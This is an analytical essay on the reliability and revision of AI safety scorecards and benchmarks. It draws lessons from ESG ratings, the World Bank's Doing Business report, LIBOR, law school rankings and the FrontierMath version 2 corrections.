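The institute keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow companies over time. All 35 indicators from December 2025 reappeared in July 2026, along with two new ones on serious safety incidents and military use. But two of the eight reviewers left and one joined, so a company's score could have changed because different people judged it. xAI also stopped answering the survey, which left reviewers with less evidence and counted against the company directly, because answering is one of the indicators.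 xAI's score fell by 0.52 points, which is too much for the panel changes alone to explain, but the published figures do not show how much of the fall came from worse safety practices and how much from less information.

SaferAI made a bigger change by counting only the companies' frameworks in its 2025 ratings. Its first ratings, reported in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024), drew on everything the companies had published, including research papers and test results. SaferAI reasoned that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a paper may describe something a company did once, and that large companies publish more. Meta's score rose from 14% to 22%, according to MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Google DeepMind had scored about twice as high as Meta in 2024, as Semafor noted, but fell behind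 it in 2025.

Meta's rise was partly real, because it had published a new framework. Google DeepMind's fall is harder to interpret. It publishes a lot of safety research, which no longer counted, and its framework uses many phrases such as "may be updated", which SaferAI marks down. The scorecards still disagree about these two companies. SaferAI put Meta ahead, 21% to 20%, AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind ahead, 20% to 5%, and the 2026 index has Google DeepMind ahead, 2.01 to 1.32. All three can be right about what they measure, and none contains a mistake that would explain why they disagree about which company is safer.

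SaferAI and the 2026 index have five companies in common, and of the ten possible pairs, they rank only Meta and Google DeepMind differently. The scorecards share evidence, however, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence in the domain on safety frameworks, and it builds on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. A mistake in either source could carry over into the index, much as wrong answers in one benchmark carry over into others built from it. SaferAI also helped write the safety framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that it rated third, with 24%. SaferAI discloses this and publishes the reasons for its ratings, so readers can check whether it was generous.

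### Few documented errors, little entrenchment

Safety scorecards have fewer known errors than the benchmarks, and most are slips like OpenAI's two letters. There is no clear public case of a scorecard keeping a fact after a company proved it wrong. When Euronews (2025) asked about the December 2025 grades, Google DeepMind defended itself by saying it takes a "rigorous, science-led approach to AI safety" and pointing to its framework, but it did not correct anything in the scorecard.

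This may mean that the facts are mostly right. The institute prints its evidence and the companies' survey answers in full, and the companies have good reason to complain about false statements that hurt them. But they have no reason to report errors in their favor, and they may settle disputes privately. The institute's web page gives an email address for corrections but lists none. The Stanford researchers were more open to challenge in their first edition, in 2023, when they sent companies their draft scores and let them contest individual points before publication.

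Scorecards have also had little time to become entrenched. SaferAI's ratings and the Future of Life Institute's index both began in the autumn of 2024, and AI Lab Watch has already stopped. The institute wants to compare editions, and every change to an indicator makes the trend harder to read. This is a mild version of the pressure that keeps old benchmarks in use. So far, the institute has still added indicators, and SaferAI has changed what it counts.

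### Disclosure improved, but did conduct?

Companies have responded to the grades most clearly on whistleblowing policies. In the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind partly because it was the only company that had published its policy. By December, Anthropic had given the institute details of its own policy and promised to publish it. The 2026 index lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as having public policies. The timing suggests that the index helped, but California had meanwhile passed SB 53, a law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies, so Anthropic may have had other reasons.

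More companies have also answered the survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented five companies' participation as a win for transparency. Meta, which did not answer the previous survey, answered the one for the 2026 edition. The index rewards these as changes in what companies tell the public.

There is no evidence that grades have changed how companies develop or release AI. Reviewers for the 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain dangers. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− in the same edition, and reviewers praised the new framework for its detailed definitions and provisions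 for outside review. A longer document with a weaker central promise could thus earn a better grade, although the change in the review panel may also have contributed to the higher grade.

A good policy does not guarantee good treatment of the people it covers. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. They found similar gaps between policy and record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. It counts in the index's favour that reviewers look past documents when journalists or courts have brought something to light, but they cannot do this for conduct that nobody has reported.

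News coverage often misses the distinction. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, wrote that experts consider Anthropic the safest AI company in the world, and contrasted this with reports linking its technology to a missile strike that killed about 120 girls at a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the system had been used. The contradiction comes partly from the word "safest", which overstates what it means to rank first among nine companies when six got a D+ or worse. The index gave Anthropic a C+, and its reviewers criticised the company's military work. As eWeek pointed out, the scores do not certify how safely a company's models perform in use.

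### What investors' ratings show

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies have a longer history and also lack an answer key. Investors buy them to decide which companies treat the environment, workers and shareholders well, but no later event shows whether a rating was right. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six leading agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) and found that correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Credit ratings, which predict whether a borrower will repay and can eventually be checked against defaults, have correlations above 0.9.

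Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted all the agencies' indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement into three parts. Differences in measurement, where two agencies assess the same quality but reach different results, accounted for 56% of it. Differences in scope, where one agency counts something that another leaves out, accounted for 38%. Differences in weights accounted for only 6%. Weights look decisive in the example of companies A and B because the domain scores are taken as given. If AI scorecards resemble ESG ratings, arguing about weights will settle little, and critics would do better to ask how each grader scored the same practice. The disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind is largely about scope, since SaferAI leaves out research that the other two graders count.

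They also found that an agency's general opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave that company in particular categories. The same could happen when a reviewer grades Anthropic or Mistral in several domains, but testing for it would require the individual grades.

*Is History Repeating Itself?* (2021), by Berg, Kornelia Fabisik and Zacharias Sautner, shows why old scores need to stay on record. It compares two copies of the data company Refinitiv's ratings for the same companies and years, downloaded at different times. Refinitiv had rewritten many of the old scores, and the median overall score was 18% lower in the later copy. Companies with better scores had earned higher stock returns in the rewritten data but not in the original. An investor who tested the ratings on the later copy would have concluded that they predicted returns, even though nobody had those scores at the time.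 The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by keeping each edition online as a dated report. A ratings site that overwrites its old scores still has the problem unless somebody archives them.

ESG research also gives the best available evidence on whether grades change companies' conduct, and that evidence is mixed. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), found that companies with poor environmental ratings later improved their environmental performance, measured by toxic emissions, more than other companies did. In *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (2022), Berg, Florian Heeb and Kölbel studied changes in ratings from another agency, MSCI. Funds that invest by ESG criteria sold companies after a downgrade, but the companies adjusted their governance practices, with no clear change in their environmental or social ones. No similar pool of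 money is invested according to AI safety grades, so there is little reason to expect them to have a stronger effect.

### The case for and against imperfect scorecards

A company that publishes nothing about its safety practices leaves outsiders with nothing to criticise, but a scorecard can penalise that silence. DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no published framework and did not answer the survey, both failed. The evidence behind the grades is useful even to readers who ignore the grades. The 2026 index reports OpenAI's disclosure that outsiders finished testing a model only "after some period of broad internal use". No other company explained how its outside tests related to its internal use of a model, and this disclosure was probably more useful than knowing whether OpenAI deserved a C or a C+. The main ranking is also fairly robust. Changing the weights leaves the top four in place,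 and the gap between Google DeepMind's and Mistral's scores is far larger than any plausible disagreement among reviewers.

Critics of scorecards can reply that the pressure leads companies to improve whatever graders can see. Writing a detailed policy costs much less than delaying a model, so a company that wants a better grade will naturally start with the policy. SaferAI's criteria measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could score well by promising to act at a danger threshold that it had set too high. One of the institute's own reviewers warned of companies marketing their products as safer than rivals' when the differences are marginal for the largest risks, and a high rank on an imperfect scorecard can help them do that.

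Companies don't always lose points for disclosing little, either. When reviewers considered whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found too little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. Meta and OpenAI had more to evaluate, including policies that their critics could hold them to. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral still all got an F for governance, so in this case companies still had an incentive to disclose.

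The pressure to publish is most useful when publication is itself the goal. A whistleblowing policy does little for employees who cannot read it, so a grade that leads a company to publish its policy is useful. The pressure is least useful when a public document is treated as evidence of something outsiders cannot see. A company's protection of its models against theft may matter more than any policy on its website, but the institute does not grade that protection because companies rarely disclose it.

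## How entrenched measures in other fields were revised or ended

The World Bank's ranking of business regulation, the interest rate LIBOR and the U.S. News law school ranking all stayed in use for years after critics had publicly identified serious flaws in them. The Bank ended its ranking in 2021, and regulators phased out LIBOR between 2021 and 2024. U.S. News changed its formula in 2023 but still ranks law schools, including those that have stopped cooperating.

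### Doing Business and the advice the Bank turned down

From 2003 the World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report scored countries on how easy their rules made it to run a domestic company. Lawyers, accountants and other experts in each country answered questions about an imaginary firm, such as how many days it would need to register. Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Business*, a review that the Bank commissioned, set out how it turned the answers into a ranking. It converted each of 41 measures to a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula

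100 × (worst − y) / (worst − best),

where y is the country's own figure. It then averaged the measures within each of ten topics, averaged the ten topics, and ranked about 190 economies by the result.

In 2008 the World Bank's evaluation office found that the Bank's Doing Business ranking assumed less regulation was better, relied on few informants, and could move a country many places after a small change in its rules. The evaluators still thought the ranking was useful. In 2013 an outside panel led by the South African minister Trevor Manuel advised the Bank to keep the report but drop the ranking. According to IPS News, the panel called this "the most important decision the Bank faces" about the report.

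The measure also had a problem of construct validity. The Bank runs a separate survey that asks real companies about their experience. Alfaro and colleagues cite a comparison that found almost no correlation across countries between the survey's figures for the time it takes to start a business and the experts' estimates. The experts had estimated how long a firm would take if it obeyed every rule, but many firms don't obey them all.

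Management accepted the panel's advice on transparency but kept the ranking. It argued that the ranking attracted attention and gave the Bank an opening to discuss reform with governments, and that somebody else would compile one if the Bank stopped. Before the panel finished, the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, said that client countries were demanding this work and that he expected it to grow (World Bank, 2013). The Bretton Woods Project's *Business as usual* (2014) described the changes that followed in 2014 as minor. The Bank also used the scores itself. By one internal count, 681 lending projects worth $15.5 billion had cited the report, used its indicators or aimed to improve them.

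Critics with influence over the Bank's funding achieved more. In 2010 the Bank removed its labour regulation indicator from the ranking after unions, governments and the International Labour Organization complained and the US Congress applied pressure. In 2020 it promised to review its tax indicator as part of an agreement over US support for new capital for its private-sector arm.

### How China kept its place

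In October 2017, a draft of the World Bank's *Doing Business 2018* report ranked China 85th, down from 78th. Chinese officials had been complaining about the country's rank, and the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers at a firm the Bank had hired, WilmerHale, used documents and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

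Aides to the president asked the *Doing Business* team to work out China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted it to 70th. The Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. The team then considered counting only the better of China's two surveyed cities, but the same change would have raised other countries too. Finally, its leaders looked for figures that experts could reasonably dispute and that could be changed without affecting any other country's score. They changed three, which raised China's score by nearly a point and returned it to 78th place.

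One point is a small change in the overall score under the Bank's formula. Taxes were one of ten topics and had four equally weighted measures, so a gain of 40 points on one tax measure would raise the overall score by 40 / (4 × 10), or one point. The evaluators had warned in 2008 that small changes could move a country many places, and this made the ranking easy to manipulate. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings, and the Fund's board kept her in the post.

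For the 2020 edition of the World Bank's *Doing Business* report, staff altered data so that Saudi Arabia replaced Jordan as the most improved country, and they left out reforms in Azerbaijan, which removed it from the list of top improvers. The Bank was selling advice to Saudi Arabia on subjects that the report scored. Machen and colleagues found that some of these changes broke only unwritten rules, so employees who objected could not cite a written one. In an internal audit, nine of the fifteen team members said they had been pressed to manipulate data, and eight of them had complied.

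Staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020. The Bank paused the report, then ended it on 16 September 2021. Its statement opened with the need for trust in the Bank's research (World Bank, 2021). Four days later, the Bank released a review by Alfaro and colleagues, who, like the 2013 panel, had recommended keeping the data and dropping the ranking. Thirteen years of criticism of the method had not ended the ranking, but the Bank stopped publishing it within months of learning that staff had altered the data. The earlier criticism may still have contributed, because management said it had taken past reviews into account.

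### A successor without an overall rank

The Bank published the first edition of the replacement, Business Ready or B-READY, in 2024. It scores each economy on ten topics and three "pillars": regulations, public services, and how efficiently the two work in practice. The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025) covers 101 economies and draws on almost 5,000 experts and 58,000 companies. The full edition, with 164 economies, is due by the end of 2026.

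Several features of Business Ready (B-READY) address the old complaints. The World Bank surveys real firms, publishes the detailed data with tools for recalculating the results, and has written down its procedures. It had more difficulty deciding whether to publish an overall score. The Bank's *Business Ready (B-READY) Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) left the matter open, and officials were still debating it when the Inquirer published *World Bank set to launch more robust, transparent business climate rankings*. According to the article, they were weighing the political pressure that rankings had invited against the nearly 4,000 reforms that rankings had helped bring about. The 2025 edition has no overall ranking and sorts economies into fifths on each pillar and topic.

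Readers have made their own rankings. In January 2026 a Philippine official welcomed his country's place as 53rd out of 101 (The Manila Times, *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report*, 2026), and the Rwandan newspaper The New Times announced that Rwanda had come first in Africa. Anyone can produce such a list by averaging the three pillar scores, as the Bank does for some charts. Alfaro and colleagues had expected this and considered it an improvement, because governments and the Bank would give less weight to a ranking that the Bank had not issued.

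No formula converts an old *Doing Business* score into a B-READY score, because the questions and respondents are different. The World Bank warns that even between the first two B-READY editions, a score may change because of reform, wider coverage or a change in method. Governments and researchers lost a way to follow progress when the old series ended, but few contracts depended on it, so it was simpler to end than LIBOR.

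### LIBOR and the contracts that depended on it

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. Each working day, every bank on a panel reported the rate at which it thought it could borrow. With a panel of sixteen, the administrator discarded the four highest and four lowest figures and averaged the other eight. Interest payments on loans, mortgages and derivatives around the world depended on this average.

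The banks on the panel also held contracts that depended on the rate. If a bank in the middle eight raised its figure by 0.08 percentage points and stayed in that group, LIBOR rose by 0.01 points. On a $10 billion contract, that was worth $250,000 over three months, so traders asked colleagues to adjust their submissions. During the financial crisis, some banks also understated their borrowing costs to look healthier.

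In 2008 The Wall Street Journal published evidence that banks were understating their borrowing costs in their LIBOR submissions, which it had compared with the cost of insuring the banks' debts against default. In 2012 American and British authorities fined Barclays about 290 million pounds for manipulating the rate, and penalties for other banks followed. The first response was to repair LIBOR. Britain made submitting figures a regulated activity, a new administrator took over in 2014, and the number of published rates fell from 150 to 35.

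These repairs dealt with dishonesty but could not supply missing data, because banks had largely stopped making the loans that LIBOR was supposed to measure. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, who then led Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), cited one rate for which the panel banks had made only fifteen relevant loans in 2016. Many banks wanted to stop submitting estimates, and the FCA had been persuading them to continue. Bailey announced that it would no longer persuade or compel them to do so after the end of 2021.

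By then an American industry committee convened by the Federal Reserve had chosen a replacement, SOFR, based on actual overnight loans secured by US government debt. British banks and investors had chosen a reformed overnight rate called SONIA. Even so, the committee's estimates of the contracts tied to dollar LIBOR rose from about 200 trillion dollars at the end of 2016 to 223 trillion at the end of 2020. This is strong evidence of lock-in. Users knew about the flaw, had an alternative and had heard a likely end date, yet most gained by using the same rate as everyone else for as long as it lasted. In late 2020 American bank supervisors told banks to stop writing new LIBOR contracts by the end of 2021. In March 2021 the FCA fixed the end dates at December 2021 for most rates and June 2023 for the main dollar ones.

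### Connecting old contracts to a new rate

SOFR was usually lower than LIBOR because it is based on loans backed by collateral, which carry less risk for the lender. Replacing LIBOR with SOFR in an old contract without an adjustment would have moved money from lenders to borrowers. The derivatives industry's trade association consulted its members and chose to add a fixed amount to SOFR, equal to the median gap between the two rates over the previous five years. For three-month dollar LIBOR, this amount was 0.26161 percentage points.

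Take a loan of 10 million dollars at three-month LIBOR plus 2%. After the change, the borrower pays three-month SOFR plus 0.26161% plus 2%. If SOFR is 5.20%, the total is 7.46161%, and interest for a 91-day quarter is

10,000,000 × 0.0746161 × 91/360 = 188,613 dollars.

Without the addition, the quarter's interest would have been 182,000 dollars, and the lender would have lost 6,613 dollars. The addition is right only on average. In a later year when LIBOR would have been only 0.10 percentage points above SOFR, the borrower pays about 16,000 dollars too much. But both sides knew the size of the addition in advance, and nobody could change it afterwards to favor one of them.

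Thousands of firms accepted this formula for their derivatives by signing a common protocol. Other contracts were almost impossible to amend. Changing the interest rate on an American bond often requires the consent of every holder, and under many older contracts the last published rate would apply permanently if LIBOR disappeared, turning a floating rate into a fixed one. In March 2022, Congress passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act, which substituted a SOFR-based rate with the fixed addition in contracts that had no workable replacement clause and protected the parties from lawsuits over the switch. In Britain, Parliament let the FCA require a "synthetic" LIBOR, which kept the old name but consisted of the new rate plus the addition. The last synthetic rates ended in September 2024, sixteen years after the newspaper published its evidence.

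### The law schools that left

By 1998, Stephen Klein and Laura Hamilton had reported, in a study for the Association of American Law Schools, that the median admission-test score of a school's new students could explain about 90% of the differences in rank in the law school ranking. The ranking therefore measured little of what schools did for students after they arrived. Deans objected for decades but kept supplying data, for the reasons Espeland and Sauder found.

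Yale Law School, which had ranked first in every edition of the U.S. News law school rankings, withdrew from them in November 2022. Harvard did the same that day, and dozens of schools followed, though Chicago and Cornell stayed. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the formula penalised schools for supporting public-interest careers. For example, it gave little credit for graduates on fellowships funded by their own school. A school with Yale's reputation risked little by leaving, but a school ranked 50th could have lost applicants by leaving first.

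U.S. News answered in January 2023 that it would keep ranking every accredited law school. It could because the American Bar Association requires schools to publish figures on admissions, employment and the bar examination, which graduates must pass to practise. The magazine dropped measures that depended on private data, such as spending per student, and gave full credit for school-funded fellowships. It cut the weight of the reputation surveys from 40% to 25% and raised the weight of employment and bar results from about 20% to 58%.

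U.S. News published the new edition in May 2023, after a delay while schools questioned some of the data. Yale and Stanford tied for first place. Many lower-ranked schools moved a long way because the new formula gave so much weight to small differences in employment. In the following edition, U.S. News averaged two years of results to make the rankings more stable. It had given the schools a formula closer to what they wanted, while showing that it could rank them without their help.

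Harvard's medical school and several others also withdrew from the U.S. News rankings in early 2023, but there is no equally complete public data on medical schools. In 2024 U.S. News replaced medical schools' numbered ranks with four tiers and left many of the schools that had withdrawn unranked. The difference suggests that withdrawal is more effective when the publisher needs information that only the ranked institutions can provide, although U.S. News may have had other reasons for the tiers.

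### Rules written after the LIBOR cases

In July 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of the world's market regulators, recommended nineteen principles for financial benchmarks. The European Union made many of them law in its Benchmarks Regulation of 2016, most of which applied from 2018.

| Subject | IOSCO principles | EU Benchmarks Regulation |
|---|---|---|
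| Conflicts of interest | The administrator should identify, disclose and manage them | It must separate the benchmark from any business that creates a conflict. If it cannot manage a conflict that comes from its ownership, it must end the conflicting activity or the benchmark |
| Changes of method | It should explain a material change in advance, take comments and publish them with its response | It must publish its procedure for consulting users, with clear notice |
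| Complaints | Staff who did not set the figure should review them, and the complainant should get a written answer | It must investigate fairly and on time, using people with no part in the matter |
| Ending a benchmark | It should have a written plan and encourage users to name a fallback | It must publish a procedure, and banks and other supervised users must keep their own written plans |

Regulators can also require the administrator of a critical benchmark to keep publishing it for a limited time while users switch to an alternative. Since 2021 the European Commission has been able to name a legal replacement for a benchmark whose end would seriously disrupt markets.

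Since 1 January 2026 the regulation's main duties have applied only to critical and significant benchmarks, to certain climate and commodity benchmarks, and to administrators that opt in. A benchmark generally counts as significant if contracts and funds worth at least 50 billion euros depend on it. Neither set of rules covers AI leaderboards, because both concern figures that determine payments or the performance of investments.

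*Doing Business* would have failed several of these tests. The World Bank sold advice to governments it ranked, and a manager changed the method weeks before publication without consulting them. Some AI measures have similar weaknesses. Arena sells to companies it ranks, and τ²-bench changed its marking criteria without proper warning.

### Which conditions brought change

| | Doing Business | LIBOR | Law school ranking |
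|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw on record | 2008 | 2008 | 1998 |
| Who kept it going | Bank management and client governments | Users with contracts, and regulators who held the panel together | U.S. News, applicants and employers |
| What forced change | Evidence of altered data | Regulators' decision to let it end | Withdrawal of leading schools |
| Link from old to new | None | Fixed addition to the new rate | Same name, new weights |
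| What replaced it | B-READY | SOFR, SONIA and similar rates | A revised ranking |

Scandal mattered most for *Doing Business*. Management could respond to criticism of the weights by improving them, but it had no answer to evidence that staff had changed data under pressure. For LIBOR, scandal led first to fines and repairs, and the rate remained in use for more than nine years after Barclays was fined. The law schools got a new formula from U.S. News without any finding that it had falsified data. Evidence of cheating can therefore speed up change, but it isn't necessary, and it does not determine whether the owner repairs or ends the measure.

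The World Bank could end *Doing Business* quickly once it wanted to, because it was the sole owner. Single ownership protected the law school ranking, because U.S. News earned money from it and nobody could overrule the magazine. LIBOR also had a single administrator, but that administrator could not simply stop without throwing trillions of dollars of contracts into doubt. Legal authority was decisive for LIBOR because regulators could set one date for everyone when no user wanted to move first, and legislators could change contracts that the parties were unable to change themselves.

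LIBOR could not end without a ready replacement, because borrowers needed some rate every day. Governments could go without a rank, so the World Bank was able to end *Doing Business* three years before B-READY appeared. The three cases show that no single condition was necessary for change every time. They don't show how often the same conditions fail to bring change, because all three measures eventually changed.

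AI coding benchmarks are closer to *Doing Business* than to LIBOR because few known contracts depend on them. A developer can drop one immediately, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. But no authority can set a date for everyone to stop using a benchmark, and its owner has less control because anyone can keep running a test whose tasks are public. If Princeton's researchers took down the official SWE-bench table, other websites could keep ranking models by the same 500 tasks.

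Withdrawing from a ranking also gives AI companies little leverage. A tester can pay for access to a released model and rank it without the developer's consent, much as U.S. News ranks Yale from public data. Companies that don't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey can withhold private evidence, but the institute still grades them and counts their silence against them.

A fixed correction like LIBOR's would be harder to find for AI tests. LIBOR's worked because LIBOR and its replacement rate usually moved together, and because everyone with the same kind of contract received the same addition. The linear relationship between old and new ImageNet scores comes close to this. But when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, Codex gained far more than Claude Code did, so adding any single number to the old scores would have misstated at least one of them.

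## Rules for revising AI measures already in use

On 12 June 2026 the research group Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems in the first. Owners of other benchmarks could make such revisions routine by numbering versions, re-grading old results, reporting results on both versions for a time, answering error reports by a deadline, setting an expiry date, and keeping the companies they rank from owning the benchmark. Epoch followed only some of these rules.

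### FrontierMath, versions 1 and 2

Expert mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours. A model may run Python code while it works, then submits a short program that returns its answer and gets one point if the answer is right. Only twelve problems are public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes to the main set, Tiers 1–3, and to Tier 4, a smaller set of research-level problems.

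| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems but fewer than 2% of the others, perhaps because few people can repair a research-level problem.

Models score higher on version 2 of FrontierMath but rank in a similar order, so the errors in the earlier version mostly lowered scores. Those errors still misled anyone who relied on the scores themselves. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that about 30% of the problems were beyond existing models, subtracted 10% for faulty problems, and concluded that 20% were too hard. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, more than the 30% thought to be out of reach.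 Many problems that had looked too hard for the models may have been faulty.

Epoch AI had looked for errors before. It reported that second reviewers had checked a random sample of problems and found about one in 20 wrong, and it offered bounties for reporting errors. It also collected errors as they came to light, and at one point it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. A low count of known errors can therefore mean that nobody has looked hard enough.

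### The company that owns the problems

OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI also has the solutions, except for a holdout of 50 problems for which it receives only the questions. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

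Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received an answer in time for OpenAI's announcement of its model o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch later admitted that it should have told them more, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems.

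This arrangement makes version 2 harder to trust than it should be. Outsiders cannot check most of the 135 corrections because they cannot see the problems, and they have to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it did not use the solutions. The holdout offers a partial check, because a model that had learned the other solutions should do worse relative to rival models on the 50 held-out problems than on the other 250. But when scores are near 50%, chance alone can produce a gap of about 15 points between the two sets, so the check would catch only a large advantage. None of this is evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement.

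### Version numbers

Once someone copies a score into a paper or a sales presentation, readers may not know which version of the test produced it. The test's owner can easily prevent this by changing the version number whenever the tasks, answer key, grader or weights change. Owners don't need permission to do this, and journals could require authors to report the version number with the score. Epoch AI plans to go further and link each of its test runs to the exact state of the code that produced it.

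Artificial Analysis uses three-part version numbers for its Intelligence Index. Version 4.1.1, in August 2026, introduced new graders and updated one test. The company updated every published result, and most models' scores changed by less than a point, although one rose by 2.7. The changes in version 5, on 27 October, were much larger. Artificial Analysis (2026) added two tests, removed three and upgraded three others. For AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, the company removed the public questions and those that no longer distinguished between models, and revised ambiguous or wrong ones.

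In August, Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63 points. In October its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, led with 58. A reader who missed the index's version number could conclude that the best models had become worse.

The new version also widened the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one from 3 points to 12. Harder tasks could explain this. The move to private material, which now makes up 60% of the index, could also explain it if developers of open-weight models had tuned them to public tests. Artificial Analysis could have separated these effects by making one change at a time and publishing the ranking after each.

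Humanity's Last Exam shows why giving a revised test a new name can be clearer than giving it a new version number. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented a set of very difficult questions from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, the test's makers then removed questions that models could answer by searching the web and replaced some of them from a reserve. The resulting set of 2,500 questions kept the old name, so two scores on "Humanity's Last Exam" can come from different questions.

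The refined version of HLE that Artificial Analysis adopted in October has its own name, HLE-Diamond. It contains 1,000 questions, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. FrontierMath's second version kept most of the original problems and repaired them, but HLE-Diamond is a much smaller selection, so a change in a model's score could have more causes. A model that correctly answers 70% of reasoning questions and 50% of knowledge questions would score 66% on a test with four reasoning questions for every knowledge question, but 60% on an evenly split test, even if neither test contained errors.

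### Re-grading and running both versions

A new version number marks an old score as out of date but doesn't correct it. Re-grading does, if someone kept the models' answers and the question was sound. If the answer key for a FrontierMath problem has 12 where the right answer is 14, Epoch can run each model's submitted program again and compare the result with 14. If the question left out a necessary condition, the models answered a different question and Epoch has to test them again, which is impossible for models that their developers have withdrawn. A leaderboard could make re-grading easier by accepting scores only from developers who also submit their models' answers.

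Reporting scores from both the old and new versions of a measure makes it easier to switch, but it can leave the flawed version in launch tables indefinitely. The measure's owner should therefore also set an end date for the old version, such as six months after the new one's release.

An overlap costs money. Another Epoch benchmark, described below, budgets $300 per model for each of 68 problems, or up to $20,400 per model. The owner could spare smaller groups a second bill of that size by paying for the overlap, and could limit it to a few models as long as they covered a wide range of scores.

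Epoch has kept FrontierMath's first version available so others can compare it with the new version. By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) said in September that it had deliberately held back updates over the summer to keep its index stable through several major model launches. It then removed GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models' scores no longer differed enough. If it had published the old and new indexes side by side, it could have made the change earlier without confusing readers who were comparing the new models.

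### Converting old scores

Some old models will never be tested on the new version. Their scores can still be useful if the owner can estimate what those models would have scored on it, a procedure that exam boards call linking. The owner runs a few models on both versions, fits a line to the two sets of scores, and uses it to convert the remaining old scores.

Suppose three models scored 60, 70 and 80 on the old version and score 66, 77 and 88 on the new one. Every new score is 1.1 times the old one:

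new score = 1.1 × old score.

A withdrawn model with an old score of 50 therefore gets 55. Deleting impossible tasks would produce exactly this line. If a share e of the old tasks was impossible, deleting them would multiply every score by 1 / (1 − e), which is 1.1 when e is one eleventh (about 9%).

The conversion has limits even then. The score of 50 is lower than the scores of all three models that took both versions, so the owner is assuming that the line continues below that range. An old score of 95 would convert to 104.5, which is above the maximum of 100. No model could have scored 95 if 9% of the tasks were impossible, so such a score would mean that the simple explanation was wrong.

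Now suppose the middle model had memorized faulty solutions. Its old score of 70 included tasks it passed only by reproducing the mistakes in the answer key, and it scores 65 on the corrected version.

| Old score | New score, equal errors | New score, unequal errors | Best line for unequal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 66 | 66 | 62 |
| 70 | 77 | 65 | 73 |
| 80 | 88 | 88 | 84 |

The best-fitting line is now 1.1 × old score − 4. It is off by 8 points for the middle model and by 4 for the other two, and it ranks the middle model second when that model is actually last. The withdrawn model's converted score drops from 55 to 51, although the model hasn't changed.

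Linking gives two withdrawn models with the same old score the same converted score, however differently the errors affected them, and a better line would not change this. If a faulty grader had rejected one model's answer format but not the other's, re-grading would separate the two models, but linking would leave them tied. Linking is therefore safe for level errors but not for order errors, which most need correcting. An owner can at least publish how far each model that took both versions falls from the line, and leave old scores unconverted when those distances are large.

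Frequent revision also makes trends harder to follow, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how fast AI is improving. Alongside version 5 of its main index, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale. This lets the main index change quickly without losing the historical record. But any scale that spans several sets of tests has to convert scores between them, and contamination that affected some models more than others can distort the result.

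### Deadlines for answering reports

A known error can last because the measure's owner never answers the person who reported it. A public error channel would list each report with its date, the evidence and the owner's decision. The owner might have to acknowledge a report within a week and decide on it within 30 days. Until the decision, a "disputed" mark beside the affected scores could warn readers and give the owner a reason to hurry.

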